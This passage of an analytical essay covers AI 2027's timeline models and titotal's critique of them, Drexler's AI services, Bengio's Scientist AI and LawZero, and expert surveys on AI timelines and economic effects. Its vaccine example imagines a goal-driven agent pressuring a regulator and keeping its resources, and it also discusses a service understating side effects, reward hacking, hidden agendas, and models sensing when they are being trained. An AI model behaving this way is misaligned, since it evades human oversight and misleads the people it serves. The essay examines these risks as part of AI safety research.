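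A follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, withdraws the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once an AI had reached a milestone. The objection now applies to the scenario's dates rather than its multipliers. An AI researcher with no weak skills is much harder to build than one with a few, and the first such researcher would have to be built without help from a superhuman one. For a long time, OpenBrain might have an AI that was superb at 95% of the work and poor at the rest. Amdahl's law applies fully to such a system, which could not reach a multiplier of 25 unless it also reduced the remaining work.

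One of the scenario's authors expects fewer gaps of this kind. A short piece of code is easy to check, but the intermediate steps of a months-long programming project are vague and hard to check, as they are in most other jobs. An AI that had learned to handle such steps in programming would therefore have much of what it needed for other work. The argument is plausible, but it also implies that the superhuman coder is harder to build, because developers couldn't train it on easily checked tasks alone.

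Computing power remains a bottleneck however skilled the AI is, because training runs still take time. Even so, Greenblatt thinks better choices and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of computing power more than 100 times as useful. He estimates that the median employee at an AI company uses it about a tenth as effectively as the best one, and he sees no sign that the gains stop at the top of the human range. He also argues that a company with OpenAI's chips but only 300 employees, all of them mediocre and 100 times slower than real people, would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI. By the same reasoning, far better and faster researchers should make much faster progress.

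The reverse test is weaker than it looks, because the slow company would leave most of its chips idle, while millions of fast researchers at one company would all be waiting for the same chips. Whether large multipliers are possible depends mainly on how much more a superhuman researcher could learn from each experiment, and the only evidence for that comes from differences between people.

### Two routes to a date

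Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to forecast the superhuman coder. One extends the trend in METR's time horizons. They started in March 2025 with a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and assumed that it was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic set the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs at a month and a half of working time, and Lifland set it at ten years, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work.

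They also had to decide whether the doublings would keep the same pace. Lifland gave a 45% chance that they would, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that they would slow down. The table shows roughly when the trend reaches each target, assuming a 2,000-hour working year.

| Required time horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
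|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

Lifland and Jurkovic then add about four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, subtract about one because companies have better models than they release, and shorten the result to account for AI's growing help with research.

The other method, which they called "benchmarks and gaps", starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems. They expected AI to match the best humans on it in about 2026. Such a system still couldn't replace an engineer, so they listed what it would lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress.

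| Gap | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large and complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests and detailed instructions | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything they overlooked | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Total in months | 42.5 | 74.6 |

Professionals at the forecasting company FutureSearch made their own estimates. They disagree with Lifland most about how hard it is to work without tests and clear instructions, which AI has continued to struggle with in 2026.

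After allowing for other influences, such as politics and the economy, Lifland's median in April 2025 was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033. According to *Comments on AI 2027*, a forum discussion, Kokotajlo's median was early 2028, and 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for each of the scenario's authors. The median can fall well after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. The authors chose 2027 when it was Kokotajlo's median and kept it after he moved to a later date. The forecasting models therefore give the date some support, but the authors did not derive it from them.

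### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who posts as titotal examined these forecasting models and their code. He mainly criticized the curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many such doublings take only 45 months in total, so the time horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028, whatever its starting value and whatever time horizon a superhuman coder needs. This is why Lifland's target in the table is more than six doublings beyond Jurkovic's but is reached only eight months later. Another forum user had earlier changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

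titotal accepts that an equation that becomes infinite can still be a useful approximation for a few years, but he found little reason to choose this one. Lifland and Jurkovic argued that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubts that this holds for models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. Fithian's later analysis is also evidence against it over the range he measured, since difficulty rose more steeply after half an hour than before. The issue has stayed open, and in AXRP's *50* (2026), an August 2026 podcast interview about the scenario, Lifland was still discussing when time horizons become infinite.

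titotal found other problems:

- Run backwards, the formula for AI's help with research implied that progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic himself had estimated that AI made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.
- The authors fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation did not use it. The forecasters entered their own date ranges instead.
- A graph that the authors had shared widely did not come from the model. Lifland later agreed that it didn't represent the model well.

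titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the data closely, but one became infinite by 2030 while the other reached only a few months.

The AI 2027 forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to fix most of them. But *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* disagrees with most of the criticisms and denies that the problems make the model bad. The forecasters had already argued that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. titotal's critique doesn't refute that, since showing that a model is weak evidence for 2027 gives no reason to prefer 2035. But it does show that the detailed probability curves add little to the forecasters' own judgement, because two reasonable curves through the same points disagree so much that the choice between them determines the predicted date.

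### The pace since April 2025

The scenario includes predictions that its authors could check, such as an 85% score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by mid-2025. They estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later revised that figure upward. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace from April 2025, the superhuman coder would arrive in about March 2028 instead of March 2027, and superintelligence in about May 2029 instead of December 2027.

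Lifland had already revised his dates in May 2025, when corrections to the two methods gave medians of 2029 and 2030. At the end of that year the authors replaced both supplements. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did. Much of the change comes from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding, one of the points titotal had criticised.

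The new model also uses a different milestone, the automated coder, which is an AI system that a company would keep if it had to choose between the system and its software engineers. Unlike the superhuman coder, it doesn't require 30 times as many agents working 30 times as fast. A company could have an automated coder well before a superhuman one, so dates for the two are not directly comparable. The new test is easier to understand but hard to apply, since no company is likely to face that choice. Forecasters have to ask staff what they would do, or infer it from how much faster the work goes.

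In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder earlier, to mid-2028, which is closer to the scenario. METR's findings at Anthropic that autumn imply that AI alone made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If half of progress normally comes from algorithms and AI speeds up only that half, algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.4 times as fast. This figure can be roughly compared with the scenario's multipliers, which reach 2 with the latest version of Agent-1 by January 2027 and 3 with Agent-2.

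By that measure, Anthropic was keeping up with OpenBrain in October 2026. But METR's estimate is uncertain, and a matching multiplier doesn't mean the work is similar. Agent-2 turns every OpenBrain researcher into the manager of a team of AIs, whereas Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

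## Expert AI imagined without goals of its own

Agent-4 is dangerous because training gives it goals that its developers did not choose. Other writers have imagined AI with as much expertise but no goals of its own. If such a system is possible, a government could hope for the discoveries of Amodei's "country of geniuses" without fearing that the AI would seize power, though it would still have to worry about the AI's owners.

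### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed one version, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a translation service takes a document and returns it in another language. It may contain a great deal of knowledge about the world, because that improves its translations, but it uses the knowledge only to translate.

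Some services develop other services, so no single service has to be an expert in everything. If a hospital needs a program that reads a new kind of scan, it can order one, and the development services train and test it. Karnofsky's automated scientist could also be a group of systems, but Drexler treats this division of labour as a source of safety.

Drexler still expects AI to speed up AI research, since that research is also a collection of tasks. But he expects many specialised systems to improve a shared technology, whereas earlier writers imagined one agent rewriting itself. People may still build agents, as one product among others. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), a set of workshop slides, he calls his account "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive".

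In Drexler's account, people decide which services to commission and what to do with the results. He accepts that AI will take over decisions in which speed is critical, such as guiding missiles or trading shares. He thinks people can keep the strategic decisions, because an AI that could make excellent decisions could suggest excellent options instead. A leader in a hurry could pick one of these options by instinct, or approve a plan in advance that allows for a fast response. The United States, for example, revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy provides for an immediate counterattack.

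### A vaccine programme done both ways

Drexler tests his model on an example from Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which people tell a superintelligent system to cure cancer. The system might steal resources or kidnap test subjects, because nothing in its goal rules this out. Drexler replies that developers would be unlikely to treat all of cancer research as a single task for a single system.

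In an invented example, a health ministry wants a vaccine against a new virus. It could give the whole job to one agent or divide it among services.

| Stage | One agent, told to protect the population as soon as possible | Separate services |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Designs candidates and picks the best | One service returns 20 candidates with estimated risks, and scientists pick five |
| Laboratory tests | Hires laboratories and changes the plan as results arrive | One service proposes experiments, and the ministry decides which to pay for |
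| Clinical trial | Recruits volunteers and decides when it has enough evidence | One service drafts the trial, another looks for flaws, and an ethics board decides |
| The regulator asks for six more months of data | Looks for the fastest way to protect people, which may include pressure on the regulator | One service estimates the costs and benefits of waiting, and the regulator decides |
| The epidemic ends | May keep its laboratories and money in case the virus returns | Each service has already stopped |

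Both designs could use the same model to invent the candidates, so they may be equally expert. They differ once the first results arrive, when the agent decides for itself what to do next. Its goal is to vaccinate the population, so anything that delays vaccination is an obstacle, including the regulator. None of the services has that goal, so none has a reason to get around the regulator.

Drexler counts human oversight as part of the task, since laws and institutions already require it for experiments on people. He also expects AI to make oversight easier. One system could describe each proposal's likely effects on people, and another could predict which parts those people would object to, so that reviewers can look at those parts first.

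Services can still do harm. If developers reward a recruitment service for signing up volunteers, it might understate the side effects. But the ethics board has a fair chance of noticing this, and the problem ends when recruitment ends.

Mistaken reliance is harder to notice. If the design service overlooks a rare heart complication, the scientists will see 20 risk estimates that all leave it out. They make the final choice, but only among options that share the error. A second service that criticizes the designs would help only if it didn't make the same mistake, so the ministry should get it from a different developer.

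### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, wants to restrict the system further. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would only explain and predict. They argue that an AI is a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). They keep the intelligence, greatly reduce the affordances and try to eliminate the goals. Removing one of the three should prevent most loss of control, but they restrict two in case one safeguard fails.

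Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to short theories that fit well. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the predictions of all the plausible theories.

Suppose a vaccine researcher asks how likely a candidate is to cause a dangerous immune reaction. Two theories explain the animal tests equally well, but one implies a risk of 0.1% and the other 20%. Scientist AI should answer about 10%. A model that had settled on the first theory would answer 0.1%, and a ministry might go ahead with a trial it would otherwise have stopped.

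Training also separates claims from facts. The system treats each sentence in its data as an observation that someone wrote it, which could be explained by the sentence being true or by the writer being mistaken or lying. Bengio and colleagues hope that a system trained to explain what people write will not imitate them, and so will not pick up human drives such as self-preservation.

They also expect the preference for short theories to make hidden agendas less likely. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's initial weight, so ten bits of "agentic instructions" would make it 1,024 times less likely at the outset. They acknowledge that the threat of hidden agendas needs more research.

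Scientist AI can propose the experiments that would best distinguish between competing theories. People then run or simulate those experiments and add the results to the data. The system keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for it to pursue a long-term plan.

Even a pure predictor can influence events. For example, a published election forecast may change how people vote. If either of two forecasts would come true once published, the system's answer would in effect determine the winner. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose asking the system what would happen if its answer had no effect on the world. A second copy of the system could assess whether releasing the answer would do harm.

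Scientist AI could guard other AI systems in a similar way, by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate is too high. Bengio and colleagues say the guard has to be at least as capable as the system it guards. This will be hard to achieve if AI companies keep putting most of their money into agents.

People could still misuse Scientist AI. A terrorist could ask it how to make a biological weapon. A user could also turn it into an agent by asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, reporting the result and asking again. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second Scientist AI to block dangerous answers, but say that laws and treaties must also support technical measures.

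Neither Scientist AI nor Drexler's services would prevent a concentration of power. Amodei's worry about a dictator who controls the "country of geniuses" is just as serious when the AIs have no goals of their own.

### A society that chooses tools

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation, imagined a society that decides to build the kind of systems Drexler and Bengio describe. Its AI Pathways project (August 2025) contains two scenarios. In the Tool AI scenario, people develop powerful but controllable systems, with an emphasis on human oversight and democratic control. The other emphasizes decentralized development of defensive technology. *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents both as plausible futures for 2035 that readers should criticize and test, not as predictions or endorsements.

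A vaccine programme in the Tool AI society would look much like the one run by services, except that people also decide which kinds of AI to build before anyone assigns a task. This decision prevents the danger from goal-directed agents only as long as everyone able to build them follows it. Someone would have to enforce it, and Barak's worry about abuse of power applies to whoever does.

The choice also sacrifices speed for safety, a trade-off discussed in an interview about the project on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. If human review delays a vaccine by a month during an epidemic, people will die who could have lived. A society would have to accept such losses for decades to avoid a catastrophe that might never have happened.

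### The demand for systems that act

The main objection to all three proposals is that people usually want AI to do the work, not just advise them. How much time they lose by staying involved depends on the work. Suppose the vaccine needs 300 days of experiments and trials however the ministry organizes them, and work stops for a day each time officials have to make a decision. The programme takes 310 days if they keep ten decisions and 500 if they keep 200. A software project that takes an AI four hours would take 28 hours if it had to wait a day for a single answer. The pressure to remove people is therefore strongest in work that doesn't depend on slow experiments, and programming is the clearest example.

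Drexler answers that leaders have little reason to hand over strategic decisions, because they would take on more risk for only a slight benefit. This argument is more convincing for a health minister than for an investor who tells an AI to make as much money as possible with minimal supervision. The investor wants the kind of open-ended agent that Drexler thinks offers no compelling advantage. Drexler also argues that if safety hardly slows development, unsafe development is best seen as a risk from bad actors. But under competitive pressure, an ordinary company might develop AI unsafely too.

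Bengio and colleagues concede more to the objection, writing that competition between companies and countries favours increasingly autonomous AI and that only global coordination can solve the problem. They hope that countries will agree on restrictions more easily if a safer kind of AI offers many of the same benefits. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that Bengio called the supposed need for agents a false choice when he launched LawZero, the non-profit that develops Scientist AI, in June 2025. In January 2026, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), he acknowledged that most leading AI companies were still pursuing agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs.

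### When services add up to an agent

Critics can also object that services might behave like an agent once someone connects them. Suppose the ministry gets tired of approving every step and adds a short program that sends the planning service's best proposal to the purchasing service and returns the results to the planning service. Each service is unchanged, but the combined system now pursues vaccination on its own. The same loop would turn Scientist AI into an agent.

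Drexler argues that a group of AI systems is not equivalent to a single agent and need not pursue any one goal. He also thinks developers can easily disrupt collusion between systems. That is a reasonable answer to the danger that separate services might conspire, but the ministry's services don't need to conspire because officials have deliberately connected them. Drexler says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study.

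He also accepts that services could build a full superintelligent agent if someone asked for one. But this agent would appear in a world that already had superintelligent advice and security, so it would have no great advantage over everyone else. This holds only if defenders are using those services before the agent arrives.

The systems that worked together in the attack on Hugging Face were already agents, so the attack is better evidence against relying on separation alone than against bounded services.

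### LawZero's safety argument

In July 2026, LawZero published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to give Scientist AI hidden goals. The argument requires training to be "consequence-invariant". Developers may reward the system for explaining a fixed set of data, but never reward or select a version because of what its answers caused in the world.

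They then consider harms that would be very hard to cause by accident. To cause one, a predictor would usually have to underestimate the danger in many answers that fit together. They argue that few predictors at any given level of error would do this by chance, and that training gives no direct push towards those few. The result is an upper limit:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of error × how much training can raise that share

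In an invented example, if the share is at most one in a billion and training can raise it at most a thousandfold, the chance is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to think both factors are small, but the proof does not establish their values for a real system.

The argument doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. It also measures safety by what the system could infer from its data. Even a perfectly honest system may therefore approve a harmful vaccine ingredient if the data contain no sign of the harm.

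The design also lacks a finished algorithm for separating claims from facts, although Bengio and colleagues say what the separation has to achieve. Their argument depends on this step, because without it the system could learn to imitate people after all.

Consequence-invariance would also be hard to maintain in a business. Companies normally keep the version of a product that customers like best, which for an AI product means selecting it by the effects of its answers. A company that sold Scientist AI would have to give up this practice or lose the proof's protection.

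### From argument to experiment

The one experiment listed on LawZero's research page used other developers' language models. The researchers hid part of a model's internal activity, or added noise to it, while the model processed a particular sentence. The models could identify the affected sentence, often perfectly. Since developers sometimes hide activity in this way during training, a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. That would be useful to know when testing any AI, but it doesn't show whether Scientist AI works, and the page lists no test of a completed Scientist AI.

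Larger tests may follow, since LawZero (2026) announced in late July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, an interview after that summer's incidents, Bengio says that LawZero has moved to shorter-term goals and now wants to show that a different way of training AI can avoid reward hacking. He compares present methods to rewarding drivers for arriving early and putting speed detectors along the road, so that they learn to slow down only near the detectors.

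LawZero is also researching ways to extend its predictor into agents, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). This gives some support to the view that prediction alone will not satisfy users, even if LawZero can make these agents safer than others.

### What the spread of agents shows

By 2026, AI agents were in wide use, including at the companies that make them. They were also doing scientific research, which Bengio wanted to do without them. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system, unrelated to Bengio's, that takes a research project from the first idea to a finished paper. One of its papers passed peer review at a conference workshop. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes AI systems that design experiments, run them in automated laboratories, process the results and start again. In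 Bengio's plan, a proposed experiment would go through people before it was run.

The objection was therefore right about what developers would build, but this doesn't mean expertise requires agency. Customers have not been able to fairly compare an agent with an equally capable Scientist AI, because nobody has shown that such a Scientist AI can be built.

Drexler's forecast is harder to judge. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a review of his report four years later, he writes that his model fits reality "quite well", although language models had developed very differently than he had expected. A single model that can translate, program and discuss biology doesn't look much like a collection of specialised services. But people still mostly give such models bounded tasks, even in AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI, where staff supervise or direct the work.

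This is weak evidence for Drexler's claim that leaders will keep making the strategic decisions. Greenblatt found that AI still had poor judgement about research, so people had a good reason to make those decisions themselves. Drexler's claim is about what leaders will do once AI's judgement improves. An AI company would test that claim if its models chose research projects better than its scientists did and a competitor had already stopped asking its own scientists.

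## Imagined systems as conditions in expert surveys

Drexler, Bengio and Amodei each reason about a system they imagined themselves. Survey researchers instead describe one system to hundreds of people and ask when it will exist, or what would happen if it did. They need the description because people mean different things by "AGI". Suppose a pollster asks two engineers when AGI will arrive. One says 2027, thinking of a program that can discuss any school subject, and the other says 2060, thinking of one that can replace every surgeon. Their answers differ by 33 years, but they may agree completely about how AI will develop.

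A shared description should prevent this, but small differences in wording can still have very large effects.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports on the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. Some questions concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others concerned the "full automation of labor", which is reached once machines could do the same for every occupation. In both cases respondents had to judge what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

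The two descriptions are very close. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all of the job. But the researchers gave the two milestones very different dates. The table shows the year by which they gave each a 50% chance of being reached.

| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
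| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results that AI Impacts published in September 2026. The researchers gave their forecasts in December 2024, 21 months earlier. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. It thinks staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it drew its sample.

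Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. They point out that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents also had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then do the same for an occupation they expected to be among the last. These earlier questions could explain a good deal of the gap, because someone who has just thought about why a machine could not replace a midwife, for example, will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task".

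The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave the probability that a milestone would be reached within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 34 years away under the first method and 17 years away under the second. The published date combines the two.

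A government that expects machines to do everything by 2047 and one that expects this by 2116 could both cite the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people have quoted the earlier date far more often. It pools both questions and gets a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. It also uses medians instead of averages and fits more flexible curves to the answers, so 2073 does not result only from pooling. The pooled figure summarises the survey more fairly than 2047 alone, but it hides the difference between the two questions, so it is unclear which event people should expect in 2073.

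The changes between rounds are more informative than the dates. AI Impacts kept the descriptions the same, so an earlier date means that respondents expected the system sooner, whatever they pictured. From 2022 to 2024, the expected date for AI that can do every task moved 18 years earlier, and the date for AI that can do every occupation moved 66 years earlier.

AI Impacts has also used high-level machine intelligence as a condition. It asked researchers to suppose that such machines exist and to judge the argument behind Karnofsky's feedback loop, that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two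 years of the machines' arrival, and an 80% chance within 30 years. For AI vastly better than people in every profession, the median was 10% within two years and 60% within 30. The typical respondent therefore thought an intelligence explosion was plausible but did not expect one to follow quickly. Because these forecasts assume the machines exist, they stay relevant whenever the machines arrive.

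The survey's best-known question is about the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2024 the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was about 18%. The question doesn't describe an AI system, so respondents had to imagine one, and it's unclear from the answers whether they feared a system like Agent-4, terrorists using a chatbot, or something else.

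### Three descriptions of AI in 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine forecasts, writes much longer descriptions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, a monthly survey the institute has run since June 2025. When the institute presented the first results, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

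In its first round, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, several of whom work at the institute, later used much the same descriptions. Some of what AI can do in each is as follows:

| Progress | Research | Software | Robots and vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Does half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes |
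| Moderate | Runs laboratories that rapidly improve solar cells | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Robots do dishes as fast as people, and taxis drive themselves anywhere |
| Rapid | Cuts years of research to months or days | Outperforms every freelance engineer | Robots can help in any home or factory |

A capability counts only if the AI is about as cheap and reliable as a professional. The AI doesn't have to be in use, so the rapid description would fit even if the law banned all the robots.

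The institute asked panelists to forecast what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for AI. On average, they expected 23% to choose the rapid description and 28% the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

Each description combines several abilities that AI may not gain at the same time. The institute acknowledges this and tells panelists to choose the best overall match. Judging by METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, AI may already exceed the software abilities in the slow description, although freelance clients give vaguer instructions than METR does. If household robots are still clumsy in 2030 while AI outperforms every programmer, one panelist will choose "rapid" and another "moderate" based on the same facts.

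### A share of votes is not a probability

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a forum post from November 2025, a critic objected that even the survey's description of slow progress assumed a lot of progress. In that description, AI can resolve most customer complaints, plan and book a family holiday, write a song as good as a major label's, and do any well-defined household errand of up to an hour as well as a competent assistant. The critic called this AGI or nearly AGI. Panelists who expected much less had no option below "slow", and the critic thought the label would lead people to treat that much progress as the minimum and raise their other forecasts.

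Calling the slow description AGI is an exaggeration, since the AI it describes rarely solves difficult problems in a new way and writes novels that need heavy rewriting. The worry about the label is more reasonable. The critic cited a 2023 survey by the same institute on human extinction by 2100 as evidence that wording can matter enormously. The median answer was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "one in X" and saw examples such as the chance of a lightning strike.

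One of the LEAP report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, considered the extinction result a special problem of measuring very small probabilities and said that "best match" already covers progress slower than the slow description or faster than the rapid one. The institute had wanted a short question, and other questions on the panel covered the extremes. Some panelists had even thought that AI had already reached the level in the slow description. Another forum user found that hard to believe and suggested a lowest option in which AI stays at its 2025 level, with a separate question about what it can do now. This would be better because panelists who disagree about present AI may choose different descriptions even if they expect the same amount of future progress.

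The critic also objected to how the institute reported the results. It had announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the question was about a share of votes. Suppose Anna is certain that opinion will be divided in 2030 and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Ben thinks there is a 23% chance that AI will be so advanced that everybody chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Anna answers 23%. Ben gives the same answer if he reports the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes, but answers 0% if he reports the more likely one. They could therefore both answer 23% even though Anna is sure that "rapid" will lose the vote and Ben thinks it has a 23% chance of winning.

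The LEAP author defended the use of probabilities at first. Nobody can settle objectively which description fits best, but the institute can count votes in 2030 and so reward accurate forecasters. In a narrow sense, an expected vote share is a probability, namely the chance that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". But readers would naturally take the announcement to be about AI, and Anna's answer shows why they would be wrong.

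The author agreed early on to add that the figures were about which scenario would be the best match. The forecasters' critic titotal, who had also examined the AI 2027 models, then persuaded the institute that the figures were not probabilities of the scenarios. By early December 2025 the institute had changed the report and its announcement, which now give the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose each scenario. This corrected the reporting but left the three scenario descriptions unchanged. The simplest test of titotal's theory would be to give half the panel a fourth description, in which AI hardly improves, and see whether the expected share for "rapid" falls.

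### Growth if progress is rapid

Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities directly. Their study, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published as a working paper in March 2026, compares academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance that progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid.

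Each respondent first forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050 taking every possibility into account, then repeated the forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. In every group, the median overall forecast was growth of 2.5% a year. This is higher than government agencies and private forecasters usually expect (2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run), but not dramatically so. Economists who expected capable AI but ordinary growth cited slow adoption, an ageing population, infrastructure shortages and the modest effects of earlier technologies.

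Given rapid progress, economists forecast the following for 2050:

- The economy grows by 3.5% a year. Across the expert groups, the forecast is around 4%.
- The share of adults who have a job or are looking for one falls to 55%, from 62% today.
- The richest tenth of households own 80% of all wealth.

All three have precedents. The economy grew about that fast after the Second World War, wealth was about that concentrated before the war, and labour force participation was about that low before large numbers of women took paid jobs.

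An economy growing at 2.5% a year doubles in about 28 years, and one growing at 3.5% doubles in about 20. Karnofsky suggested that an automated scientist could shorten the doubling time to one year or even one month. The rapid description includes something close to his system, an AI that can do years of research in months or days, as well as robots that can help in any factory. The economists and Karnofsky therefore differ by a factor of 20 or more on the doubling time that very similar systems would produce. Economic theory does not settle which estimate is right, and Karger and colleagues cite one model of an economy with AGI in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year.

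A forecast that assumes rapid AI progress also includes changes that AI doesn't cause. Experts attribute only about half of the fall in labor force participation to AI, or about 10 million jobs. Much of the rest would happen anyway as the population ages.

Respondents also predicted how each of six policies would affect growth and participation, both overall and given rapid progress, and said whether they supported it. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining for workers affected by AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% supported a job guarantee. The public favoured both targeted and broad measures. The economists' preferences fit their forecasts fairly well, since most people would still have work if AI lowered participation by a few percentage points over 25 years. They fit Amodei's forecast of rapid job losses much less well, since he expects AI to learn the jobs people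 retrain for.

### Which AI arrives and what it would do

Two economists may disagree about future growth because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Each respondent gave both probabilities and conditional forecasts, so Karger and colleagues could separate these two sources of disagreement with a variance decomposition. Variance is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean.

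An invented example with only slow and rapid progress shows how a decomposition can work. Each economist's overall forecast is:

overall growth = chance of rapid × growth if rapid + chance of slow × growth if slow

Suppose all four economists expect 2% growth if progress is slow.

| Economist | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Overall growth forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 3% | 2.2% |
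| B | 60% | 3% | 2.6% |
| C | 20% | 7% | 3.0% |
| D | 60% | 7% | 5.0% |

The average forecast is 3.2%, and the variance is 1.16. If everyone expected the average effect of rapid progress, 5% growth, A and C would forecast 2.6% and B and D would forecast 3.8%. The variance would then be 0.36, which is the part due to disagreement about which AI will arrive. If everyone instead gave rapid progress the average chance, 40%, but kept their own views of its effects, A and B would forecast 2.4% and C and D would forecast 4.0%. The variance would then be 0.64, which is the part due to disagreement about effects. The remaining 0.16 arises because the two disagreements multiply each other, which is why D, who is above average on both, has a forecast so far above the rest.

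total variance = which AI arrives + what it would do + the two combined

1.16 = 0.36 + 0.64 + 0.16

In this group, more than half of the disagreement is about the effects of rapid progress. If the four agreed on the chance of rapid progress, their growth forecasts would still range from 2.4% to 4.0%, compared with 2.2% to 5.0% before. In real data, people who expect rapid progress may also tend to expect large effects, and then the two sources of disagreement no longer add up so neatly to the total.

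Karger and colleagues find the same pattern among real experts. The experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. The economists' overall forecasts are fairly close together, but they diverge when all the economists assume rapid progress. Differences between groups are also small compared with differences within each group, so the experts do not divide neatly into optimistic engineers and sceptical economists.

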